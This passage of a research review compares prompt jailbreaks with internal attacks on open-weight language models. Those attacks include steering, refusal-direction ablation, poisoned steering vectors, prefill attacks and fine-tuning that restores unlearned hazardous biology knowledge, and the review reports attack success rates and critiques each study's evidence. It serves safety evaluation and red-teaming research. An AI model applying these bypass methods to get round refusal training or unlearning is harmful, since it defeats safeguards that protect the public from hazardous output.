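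Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In one, they switch off everything except the values that encode a token's position, so an activation depends only on its position in the text. Steering could then make the two activations coincide only if all the prompts in one contrasting set had one particular length and all those in the other had another, which the assumptions rule out. The proof adapts the method Nikolaou and colleagues used to show that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Mishra and colleagues also use that earlier result to extend their conclusion from random weights to trained ones. The result applies to all prompts at once because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many events of probability zero together have probability zero.

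Someone could still choose a steering vector to make one steered activation match a natural one. A further theorem shows that the match would almost surely not hold at the next token. The theorems cover only adding a vector at every token position. They don't cover weight attacks or ablation, which removes a different amount from each activation.

### Inversion and many-shot tests

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

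They first tried to recover text from activations, using an algorithm that tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, then moves to the next position. With natural activations, the algorithm recovered the original prompts. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When the researchers made the algorithm pick the nearest token anyway, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model then responded as it would without steering.

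This is good evidence only against a matching prompt of the same length. The first position has only as many possible natural activations as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so failing to find a match there is unsurprising. A longer prompt could put other text before the request and reach many more states.

The second test therefore used many-shot prompts, which show the model a series of harmful questions with compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to refuse less often. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added, and were closest with no examples. If the prompts worked in the same way as steering, the activations should have moved closer. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance also rose, but only slightly.

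The many-shot result suggests that a prompt and a steering vector can bypass refusal through different internal mechanisms. The result is weaker evidence about harmful answers, because the researchers judged success by keyword matching. In one example, the model was asked for a program to break into a secure network and instead described a program to promote one.

### Whether an exact match matters

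Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering doesn't imply a weakness to prompts, and that evaluators should report the two separately. The theorem supports the first conclusion, but it doesn't show that a jailbreak is absent or even unlikely, because an attacker doesn't need to reproduce the steered state to get a harmful answer.

Many different states can lead to the same words. If a model always picks the most probable next token, a small enough change in its activations leaves the same token on top, so a steered state that leads to a harmful word normally has a whole region around it that leads to the same word. One of the researchers' own experiments shows how loose the connection can be. They put a steered answer into a prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. It did so word for word, yet its activations still didn't match the steered ones. (This was no real jailbreak,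 since the prompt already contained the answer.)

The theorem also gives no minimum distance between steered states and the natural states that prompts produce. By analogy, a random real number from 0 to 1 has zero probability of being an exact multiple of 0.01, but it is always within 0.005 of one. Natural states could be spread through the relevant part of activation space in the same way, or they could be far from every steered state. The inversion and many-shot tests found large distances, but only for the prompts tested. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether prompts can produce states close to steered ones.

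They also leave open the effect of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Any real computer has limited precision, so the activation space is finite and the argument from probability zero no longer strictly applies. For instance, an activation of 2,048 16-bit numbers has at most 2^32,768 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 2,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share the same activation at their last token, though none of them necessarily matches a steered activation. The researchers repeated their tests on a Llama model quantised to 4 bits and again found no match.

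Other work suggests that how closely steering resembles prompting depends on the kind of steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an instruction in a prompt as a form of steering and compares its effect on activations with that of standard steering methods, which did not imitate prompts faithfully. Steering came closer to the effect of a prompt, and worked better, when its strength varied from token to token. Even then, this simple form of steering could not reproduce the effect of more complex instructions. The experiments tested instruction following and personas rather than harmful requests, but they suggest that a failure under one fixed steering vector is weak evidence of what prompts can do, and that more prompt-like perturbations might provide better evidence.

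### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, May 2026) offers a theory of why prompts can still jailbreak safety-trained models. The theory concerns small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request. Some changes alter what the model takes the request to mean. A change along a refusal-escape direction preserves that meaning, to a first approximation, but moves the model from refusing towards answering.

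To find one, take the gradient G, which is the direction of change in the input that most increases the model's tendency to answer. Then remove the part of G that lies in U, the set of directions that affect the harmful meaning:

R = G − (the part of G in U)

If R is zero, the model's refusal locally depends only on the meaning of the request, which is what safety training is supposed to achieve. Suppose instead that the input has two coordinates, the first for harmful meaning and the second for style, and that G = (−3, 2). Then R = (0, 2), and increasing the style coordinate by 0.1 increases the tendency to answer by about 0.2 without changing the request's meaning.

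Chen and colleagues prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some of these, such as those from normalisation layers, vanish only under special conditions. To eliminate R, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel these contributions around every harmful request while still working normally on harmless ones. The theory assumes that the functions involved are real-analytic, and two such functions that agree on an open region must agree throughout the connected region containing it. So if the layers must compute different functions on harmful and harmless requests, no single set of weights can provide both exactly.

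That "if" makes the theorem conditional, and Chen and colleagues do not prove that every real model faces this conflict. They accept that making R small might be enough protection, but leave the question of whether suppressing R makes jailbreaks less successful to future work.

Experiments tested the theory on five open-weight models and five kinds of prompt attack, with 100 pairs of a refused request and a successful jailbreak for each combination. Each test gradually blended the embeddings of the request into those of its jailbreak. In many cases the model started to give harmful answers within the first 5% of the blend. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local shift from refusing to answering, but the set-up partly guarantees this because it defines the harmful meaning using only the tokens of the original request. When a jailbreak keeps the request and adds new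 text, the added text therefore can't count as a change in meaning.

The blended inputs also aren't text. An attacker who can only write tokens can't take an arbitrarily small step along a refusal-escape direction, and the nearest real wording may be too far away to have the predicted effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their account of meaning is local and first-order, and they don't prove that a working prompt exists for any given model.

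## Experiments that attack the same model through prompts and through activations

In theory, a model could withstand every prompt and still fail under steering. Researchers can investigate how common such models are by running prompt attacks and activation attacks on the same model, with the same requests and the same judge. If the two succeed about equally often, the activation attack has revealed little that the prompts didn't. If the activation attack succeeds far more often, the model may have a weakness that prompts can't reach, or the researchers may have used a weak prompt attack. In several published comparisons, it is unclear which explanation applies.

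### Removing one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2024. In all 13 chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction from the activations made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. In the largest model from each of five families, removing the direction changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic by at most 1.5 points, but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Editing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model to remove the direction cost less than $5 in computing.

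They compared the weight edit with prompt attacks on six of the models, using the 159 requests and the classifier of HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. On Qwen 7B, the edit succeeded on 79.2% of requests, and adversarial suffixes fitted to each request succeeded on 79.5%. On Qwen 14B, the rates were 84.3% and 83.5%. A single edit for all requests thus worked about as well on these two models as a new search for each request. On the Llama 2 models, the suffixes succeeded more often than the edit, at 34.5% against 22.6% on the 7B model and 36.0% against 4.4% on the 70B model.

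The Llama figures are for models run with the default system prompt. Without it, the edit's success rate on the 70B model rose to 62.9%. Arditi and colleagues gave no matching figure for the suffixes. An attacker who downloads the weights but uses only text can also leave out the system prompt, so comparing 62.9% with 36.0% would be unfair to the prompt attack.

They also examined the activations of Qwen 1.8B as it read harmful requests with one adversarial suffix attached. The suffix suppressed the refusal direction so strongly that the harmful requests closely resembled harmless ones along it. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. The experiment covered only one suffix on one small model, but it shows that a prompt can have some of the same effect as ablation, even though prompts almost surely can't reproduce a steered state exactly.

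### Removing several directions

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Ablating a direction left other components of refusal in place.

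In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (November 2025), Piras, Mura and colleagues tested an attack that removes several related directions at once. They extracted candidate directions from a model's activations on harmful requests, then searched for the combination whose removal produced the most harmful answers. They ran it on eight open-weight models, using HarmBench's requests and classifier, and compared it with two prompt attacks. One was the adversarial suffix. The other put each request into a fixed template and added a suffix found by random search.

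On Llama 3 8B, the gap between ablation and prompt attacks depended greatly on which prompt attack was used. Ablation succeeded 88.1% of the time, the plain suffix attack 1.9% and the template attack 91.2%. A study that tested only ablation and the plain suffix would have reported a gap of 86 points. Llama 3 8B was the only model on which a prompt attack beat ablation, but the results on Gemma 2 9B were similar, with 96.3% for ablation, 5.0% for the plain suffix and 93.7% for the template. On all seven models with ordinary safety training, the template attack came within 12 points of ablation or beat it.

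The eighth model was a version of Mistral 7B hardened by representation rerouting, a training method that diverts the activations a model would otherwise use to write harmful answers. The two prompt attacks succeeded on 0.6% and 1.6% of requests, while removing a single direction succeeded on 5.0% and removing several succeeded on 25.8%. The last figure is the best of six results, one for each number of directions from two to seven, but the other five were between 16% and 21%. Tampering exposed a weakness that both prompt attacks missed. A prompt attack designed for this defence might narrow the gap, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

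Piras and colleagues did not put equal effort into each attack in this study. Both prompt attacks tailored their text to each request, which should raise their success rates, while ablation removed the same directions for every request. But the researchers chose those directions by trying up to 512 combinations on a separate set of harmful requests.

The same internal attack can give different results when different teams run it. Piras and colleagues measured a 0.0% attack success rate after removing a single direction from Llama 2 7B, and said they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for that model on the same benchmark. Removing several directions raised the rate to 59.1%, about the same as the template attack's 57.9%. A tester who had stopped at one direction would have concluded that this model resisted internal attacks better than prompt attacks.

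### One forced word against steering

Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a much simpler attack, which forces the model to begin its reply with one particular word. They tested seven small models on 572 harmful requests and judged the answers by keyword matching.

| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
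| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latently trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

On five of the six ordinary models, the forced word's success rate came within about six points of steering's. On the sixth, Gemma 3 1B, the gap was about 23 points. In the last row, latent adversarial training completely stopped the forced word but hardly reduced the success of steering.

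The 91% matters to anyone considering releasing such a model's weights, because it suggests that the training would not stop someone who can steer the model. The 0% is weaker evidence about prompts. After 572 failures in 572 attempts, we can be fairly confident that this attack would work on fewer than about 0.5% of similar requests. But Sheshadri and colleagues got some other prefills and hand-written jailbreaks to work on their own latently trained Llama 3 8B, so the true gap between prompts and steering on such a model is probably smaller than 91 points.

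The scoring also raises doubts. On three of the smallest models, roughly half of the requests counted as successes without any attack. These models may comply readily, or they may refuse in words that weren't on the list of refusal phrases. A stricter judge might lower the success rates for both attacks, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The forced word, which Mishra and colleagues call a black-box attack, is a prefill attack, so the table doesn't show how well any of these models would resist an attacker who can only send messages.

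### Random and benign steering

The internal attacks described so far all deliberately targeted refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in random directions instead. Before steering, the models refused all 100 test requests. With random steering, they gave harmful answers 1% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and the request. The average was 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose MMLU score fell by less than 1% at that steering strength. The judge, a Qwen3 8B model, counted incoherent answers as safe, and 94% of its harmful verdicts matched human labels, so these rates, though low, are better evidence of real harmful answers than keyword matching would be.

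They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into concepts that people can often interpret. Developers use such features to control traits such as writing style. The average success rate was again 4.6%, and 817 of the 1,000 features broke refusal on at least one request.

That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because each feature was tried on 100 requests. If every feature had an independent 4.6% chance of success on each request, about 99% of them would succeed at least once. The actual share was 82%, so some features must be much more dangerous than others. The most effective one succeeded on 35 of the 100 requests. A provider would struggle to screen out the dangerous features, because the most effective ones had harmless labels and success on one category of request didn't reliably predict success on another.

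Weak random vectors can also add up to a strong attack. Korznikov and colleagues combined random vectors that had each worked on the same request, then tested the combined vector on the other 99 requests. The success rate on Falcon 3 7B rose from 5.7% with ordinary random vectors to 63.4%, and on Llama 3.1 70B it roughly doubled to 50.4%. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the combined vector did worse than random ones. The attack required only the ability to steer the model and read its answers. The researchers also used a harmless-looking feature to get harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B through a company's public steering service. Activation attacks can therefore reach an API-served model if its provider offers steering, although most providers don't.

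An attacker might also get someone else to apply the vector. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes vectors advertised for an innocent purpose, such as controlling the language of a reply, but built by an attacker from poisoned data. They raised the attack success rate by 19 to 51 points compared with clean vectors applied at the same strength. In six of eight cases, the poisoned vector worked for its advertised purpose on harmless requests about as reliably as the clean one, so a developer who tested only that would have little reason to discard it.

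In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied random perturbations to 12 open-weight models, one layer at a time, using 100 harmful requests and QwQ-32B as the judge. Their main measure counts an attack on a request as successful if the perturbation worked at any layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, this rate was 92%, compared with 18% for the unperturbed model. But the attack had about 30 tries at each request, one per layer. The success rate at the best single layer was 42%, which is a fairer comparison with a single prompt. Two other random draws gave best-layer rates of 56% and 65%, so this figure also depends heavily on the draw.

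Gu and colleagues also combined their perturbation with an adversarial suffix. On Llama 3.1 8B, the suffix alone had a success rate of 14% and the combination 93%. They conclude that perturbations make prompt attacks much more effective. But the perturbation had already reached 92% without the suffix, so the suffix may have contributed almost nothing. On Llama 3.2 3B, the combination did worse than the perturbation had done alone, 86% against 94%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it did better, 96% against 80%. (These comparisons are rough, because the combined test used very short answers and the other test may not have.)

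*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the two kinds of attack reinforce each other. Li and colleagues steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits such as sycophancy and openness, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, and it was largest when steering was combined with simple jailbreak templates.

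The direction of each vector largely predicted its effect. Under one template, vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction raised the success rate and vectors that pointed along it lowered the rate, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Vectors that strengthened refusal also made models refuse more harmless requests.

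Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction. On the five larger models, this reduced the average effect on the success rate by only about 15% to 25%, so most of the effect didn't depend directly on that part. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. A defence that protected only this direction would therefore probably miss many of the ways steering can weaken refusal.

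### Prefill attacks on 50 models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use prefill attacks, which are a borderline case between prompts and tampering. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), working at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, ran the largest test so far in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 strategies on 50 models from six providers, with five versions of each strategy, for 115 attempts per request. The 179 requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it strongly helpful to someone seeking to do harm.

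They also sent every request 115 times without a prefill, a control that most of the other studies lack. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 96.6% |
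| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 75.4% |

For the first two models, repetition alone was nearly enough. Llama 3 8B had complied with only 3.8% of unattacked requests in the test by Mishra and colleagues. That study used different requests and a different judge, but the number of attempts probably explains much of the difference. The Qwen instruct models are stronger evidence for the effect of prefilling, because they almost always refused without it. Size offered little protection, since small and large models had similar rates within most model families.

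Some models that reason before they answer resisted prefill attacks better. When Struppek and colleagues put the prefill into the reasoning stage of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 25.1% of requests succeeded at least once. When they skipped that stage and prefilled the final answer, every request succeeded at least once. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general strategy worked on 32.4% of requests. A prefill written for that model raised this to 54.8%, and ending its reasoning early raised it to 83.8%.

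Several other reasoning models often gave the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning usually contained well-organised instructions. This makes sense for an open-weight model, whose user can read everything it writes. If a provider accepted prefills but hid the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal, so the published success rates would overstate the danger.

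Skipping the reasoning stage made gpt-oss-120b less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of problems on a mathematics test, but almost every general prefill strategy lowered its score by 10 to 54 points. A prefill written for this model kept the reasoning stage and lowered the score by only 4.8 points, while still succeeding on 92.2% of harmful requests. Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning, so even the larger losses may offer little protection. They did not test technically complex requests, where the losses would presumably matter more.

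They also compared prefilling with a weight attack, using abliterated versions of three of the models. With five runs per request and no prefill, these versions had success rates of 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling achieved 100%, 97.2% and 75.4%, but with 115 attempts per request, from which the attacker would have to pick out the useful answers.

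Neither attack consistently produced better answers. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers from successful attacks for clarity, completeness and depth. It preferred the prefilled answers in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated ones in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Developers of open-weight models should still take prefilling as seriously as abliteration, because prefilling requires no change to the model. A safeguard that only makes the weights harder to modify might not stop it.

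### The rates side by side

The table below lists the main comparisons. Most of the wide gaps between the two kinds of attack involve either a model with extra safety training or a weak prompt attack. On models with ordinary safety training, strong prompt attacks and prefill attacks with many attempts usually worked almost as well as the internal attack. Within a row, the two attacks often had different numbers of attempts.

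| Study | Model | Prompt attack | Internal attack | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Suffix for each request: 34.5% | One direction removed: 22.6% | HarmBench classifier |
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 7B | Suffix for each request: 79.5% | One direction removed: 79.2% | HarmBench classifier |
| Piras and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Template and suffix: 91.2% | Several directions removed: 88.1% | HarmBench classifier |
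| Piras and colleagues | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Template and suffix: 1.6% | Several directions removed: 25.8% | HarmBench classifier |
| Mishra and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Forced first word: 92.8% | Steering: 99.0% | Keyword matching |
| Mishra and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, latently trained | Forced first word: 0.0% | Steering: 91.0% | Keyword matching |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Plain request: 0% | Random steering, average: 4.6% | Qwen3 8B |
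| Gu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Suffix: 14% | Random perturbation, best layer: 42%; any layer: 92% | QwQ-32B |
| Li and colleagues | Six models, 3B to 32B | Plain requests and simple templates | Trait steering: changes of up to +57 and −50 points | GPT-4o-mini |
| Struppek and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Prefill, 115 attempts: 100% | Abliterated, five runs: 98.3% | Two judge models |
| Struppek and colleagues | Qwen3-Next Thinking | Prefill, 115 attempts: 75.4% | Abliterated, five runs: 78.2% | Two judge models |

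## Correlation studies: whether tampering results predict unseen prompt attacks

Before releasing a model, a provider can't test it against prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it can fine-tune the model or perturb its activations, and the results might help predict how well the model will resist those later attacks. To find out, researchers need to test many models and check whether the ones that do worst under tampering also do worst under prompt attacks.

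Che and colleagues ran the main study of this kind in 2025. They report that tampering tests can give an upper estimate of what prompt attacks achieve, meaning a figure that prompt attacks should not exceed. They also report that tampering results can predict the success of prompt attacks, because the two rise and fall together.

A tampering test can give a safe upper estimate of how often prompt attacks succeed but fail to rank models by vulnerability, or the reverse. Suppose the best prompt attack succeeds on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests for three models. A fine-tuning attack that succeeds 90% of the time on all three gives a safe upper estimate, but doesn't show which model is weakest. A pruning attack that succeeds 2%, 4% and 6% of the time ranks the models correctly, but understates the prompt attack's success rate by a factor of five.

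### Sixty-five models with suppressed biology knowledge

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65. They then measured how much hazardous knowledge each model could still show on a multiple-choice test, where guessing scores about 25%.

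Each model underwent eleven attacks, five through prompts and six on its internal state. The prompt attacks were two gradient-based searches for adversarial text, a search guided by how probable the text is, an attack that used a second model to refine its text, and a prompt written by hand. Two of the internal attacks perturbed activations, one at the token embeddings and one at a deeper layer. The other four changed the weights. One pruned the model by setting its least important weights to zero, and another, benign fine-tuning, trained it further on ordinary text. The last two fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one by changing all its weights and the other by training a small set of added weights.

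Each attack had to work on all questions without refitting, so a higher score should reflect recovered knowledge rather than an attack that forces one particular answer. The table shows the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Method | What the training does | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
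| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Raises errors on hazardous text while limiting them elsewhere | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Adds internal perturbations during training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
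| ELM | Imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Diverts activations on hazardous topics | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions that hazardous answers depend on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

The unlearning score is

(hazardous knowledge lost − general ability lost) / (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

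For representation rerouting, the hazardous knowledge score fell by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, so its unlearning score is 0.43 / 0.45, or about 0.96. TAR lost nearly as much hazardous knowledge, but its general conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, so its unlearning score was 0.09. Che and colleagues used these scores as weights in most of their later analysis, so badly damaged models had little influence on it.

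ELM shows the usual pattern. Unlearning reduced the model's score to chance. The best prompt attack recovered 14 points, while the best internal attack recovered 47, slightly more than unlearning had removed. The knowledge was evidently still in the weights, or a little training was enough to restore it.

### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. As a tougher test, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a proprietary prompt attack that the defence developers had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

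Fine-tuning was also quick. Che and colleagues report that it restored suppressed knowledge within 16 training steps, although their list of runs includes some with 25 or 50. A single step of full fine-tuning added more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, with only one of nine fine-tuning runs adding more than 10 points, but the model was so damaged that few people would want to use it. The gradient-based prompt searches needed thousands of passes through the model, so anyone who has the weights can test it with less compute by fine-tuning.

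The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it appears because the models are not independent. Eight versions from the same training run are bound to resemble one another, and all 65 models descend from Llama 3 8B Instruct. With 65 independent models and one exception, we could be 95% confident that the upper estimate fails on no more than about 7% of similar models. If we instead treat each unlearning method as a single observation, even eight successes out of eight would be consistent with failure on up to about 31% of new methods. Che and colleagues acknowledge the dependence in a footnote and report no formal hypothesis tests for their correlations.

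The upper estimate is also loose. Leaving TAR aside, the best internal attack in the table ended 23 to 40 points above the best prompt attack. For representation rerouting, a tester would report 66% where five prompt attacks managed 28%. A future prompt attack might close some of that gap, or no prompt might ever do so, and these results can't tell us which. (How much of a safety margin a developer should keep is a matter for the release decision.)

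The internal scores are also a poor guide to how the methods rank under prompt attacks. Of the seven remaining methods, RMU ranked first under internal attack, at 57%, but fifth under prompt attacks. Seven methods are too few to measure a correlation, but the difference in ranking illustrates why Che and colleagues recommend other internal attacks as predictors.

### Perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning as predictors

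Across the 65 models, embedding perturbation, deeper-layer perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning tended to be more successful on models that were more vulnerable to prompt attacks. This may be partly because these attacks are weaker than fine-tuning on biology papers, which also teaches the model and can restore knowledge that no prompt would bring out. An attack that only disturbs the suppression may better measure how fragile the suppression is.

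Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the eleven attacks related to one another. The method takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and describes the variation between models using components, which are weighted combinations of the columns. One component would be enough if the results of all eleven attacks always rose and fell together, while eleven would be needed if they were unrelated and varied equally. Three components covered 89% of the variation. The first mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, which fits the division between upper estimates and predictors.

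Che and colleagues take the small number of components as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, but it may partly reflect which attacks they chose. Their five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so their results were nearly redundant. Internal attacks correlated less, both with prompt attacks and with one another, which Che and colleagues attribute in an appendix to different mechanisms. Both readings can be partly right. To add useful information about prompt attacks, an internal attack must have something in common with them without behaving exactly like them.

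Prompt attacks also vary more than these five do. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes tests of 30 prompt attacks on 10 models, all scored by the same judge. Success was extremely uneven across attacks, even on newer and stronger models, and some models that did well overall were highly vulnerable to particular attacks. A predictor that works for five similar attacks may miss these vulnerabilities.

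A tester will normally have some prompt results already, so the practical question is how much tampering results add. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, then checked them on models from unlearning methods left out of the fitting. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual results (r) was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when internal attacks were also allowed, which raised the variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

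Part of this gain may come from how Che and colleagues chose the inputs. They compared the best set of four prompt attacks with the best set of four attacks of any kind. Counting the UK attack, and with one prompt attack held out at a time, there are 5 possible prompt-only sets and 330 sets overall. The 330 include the 5, so the best of them can't do worse, and with so many candidates one may do well by luck. Che and colleagues think the test understates the gain. Their two most effective prompt attacks correlated at 0.88, so holding one out usually left a close substitute among the inputs, whereas a new attack might have none. The gain applied only to predictions of the worst prompt result. Internal attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average result.

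Prediction weakened as tests differed more from the original set-up. Correlations with the UK institute's attack were lower, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted its results. Che and colleagues also tried a separate biology test from the same institute, and scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64. After they allowed for this correlation, the results of most internal attacks on the first test did little to predict results on the second, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. Tampering may therefore help a tester anticipate a new attack on a known task more than a failure on a new task.

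### Nine refusal-trained models

Most jailbreaks target a model's training to refuse, which is a different safeguard from suppressing its knowledge. Che and colleagues repeated the study on nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured harmful compliance with the StrongREJECT score. Eight, including the original, were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was uncensored.

Fine-tuning again gave an upper estimate for the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one. But there was no clear correlation between internal attacks and the best of those prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Three components covered 96% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it would be with more models, since nine models can vary along at most eight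 components.

Che and colleagues then tested the same nine models with Cascade, a proprietary attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The success of the internal attacks correlated with Cascade's but generally did not exceed it, so tampering did not give an upper estimate for this stronger attack. For the simpler prompt attacks, tampering had given an upper estimate but showed no clear correlation.

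The Cascade result is consistent with the inclusion argument, because the tampered models were tested only on single requests. A tester who wants an upper estimate should attack the tampered model with the strongest known prompts, including multi-turn ones.

### Plain requests as a rival predictor

Any predictor should beat the method that takes the least compute, which is to send harmful requests with no attack. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 33 open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models. It tested how well plain requests, prefill attacks and perturbations of the token embeddings each predicted the combined success of six prompt attacks, which together used 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests.

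Across model families, plain requests came closest to matching the combined attack's ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical order). The embedding attack and prefilling reached 0.90 and 0.79, with prefilling generally the weaker predictor. On one high-end chip, the full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request, the embedding attack about five seconds, and a plain request about one second.

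Most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests, so a small test often finds no failures and can't distinguish a fairly safe model from a very safe one. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models best only when at least 50 were used. With fewer, embedding attacks ranked models better, and their success rates also had a more linear relationship with those of the prompt attacks. This also held among variants of Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the missing correlation in the study by Che and colleagues may be partly due to its small sample of nine models.

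These results support using embedding attacks as a predictor beyond a single model family, but they also suggest that a predictor is less necessary. A provider that only wants to rank its models by resistance to familiar jailbreaks can learn most of the order by sending enough ordinary harmful requests. The ranking may not carry over to other kinds of attack. In the prefill study of 50 models, Llama 3 8B and a large Qwen3 model had very different results on repeated plain requests, but prefilling broke both about equally often. Beyer and colleagues didn't test pruning or benign fine-tuning, the two predictors that held up best in the earlier study.

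### Identically trained models with different weak points

All these correlations concern how often a model fails overall. Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts, and a provider trying to block particular attacks needs to know which prompts make its model fail.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three models from separate runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

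Two copies of the same pretrained model that were safety-trained separately had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts, after correcting for sampling noise. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model, out of 91, also worked best on 67% of copies from the same pretraining run, but on only 27% of models from another run on the same data.

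"Different jailbreaks" slightly overstates the result, since 0.811 is still a high correlation. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. Much the same prompts were dangerous across runs, but the details differed, including which prompt worked best. The models are tiny by current standards, and the main judge missed many refusals, though human labels on four of the models showed the same kind of difference between pretraining runs.

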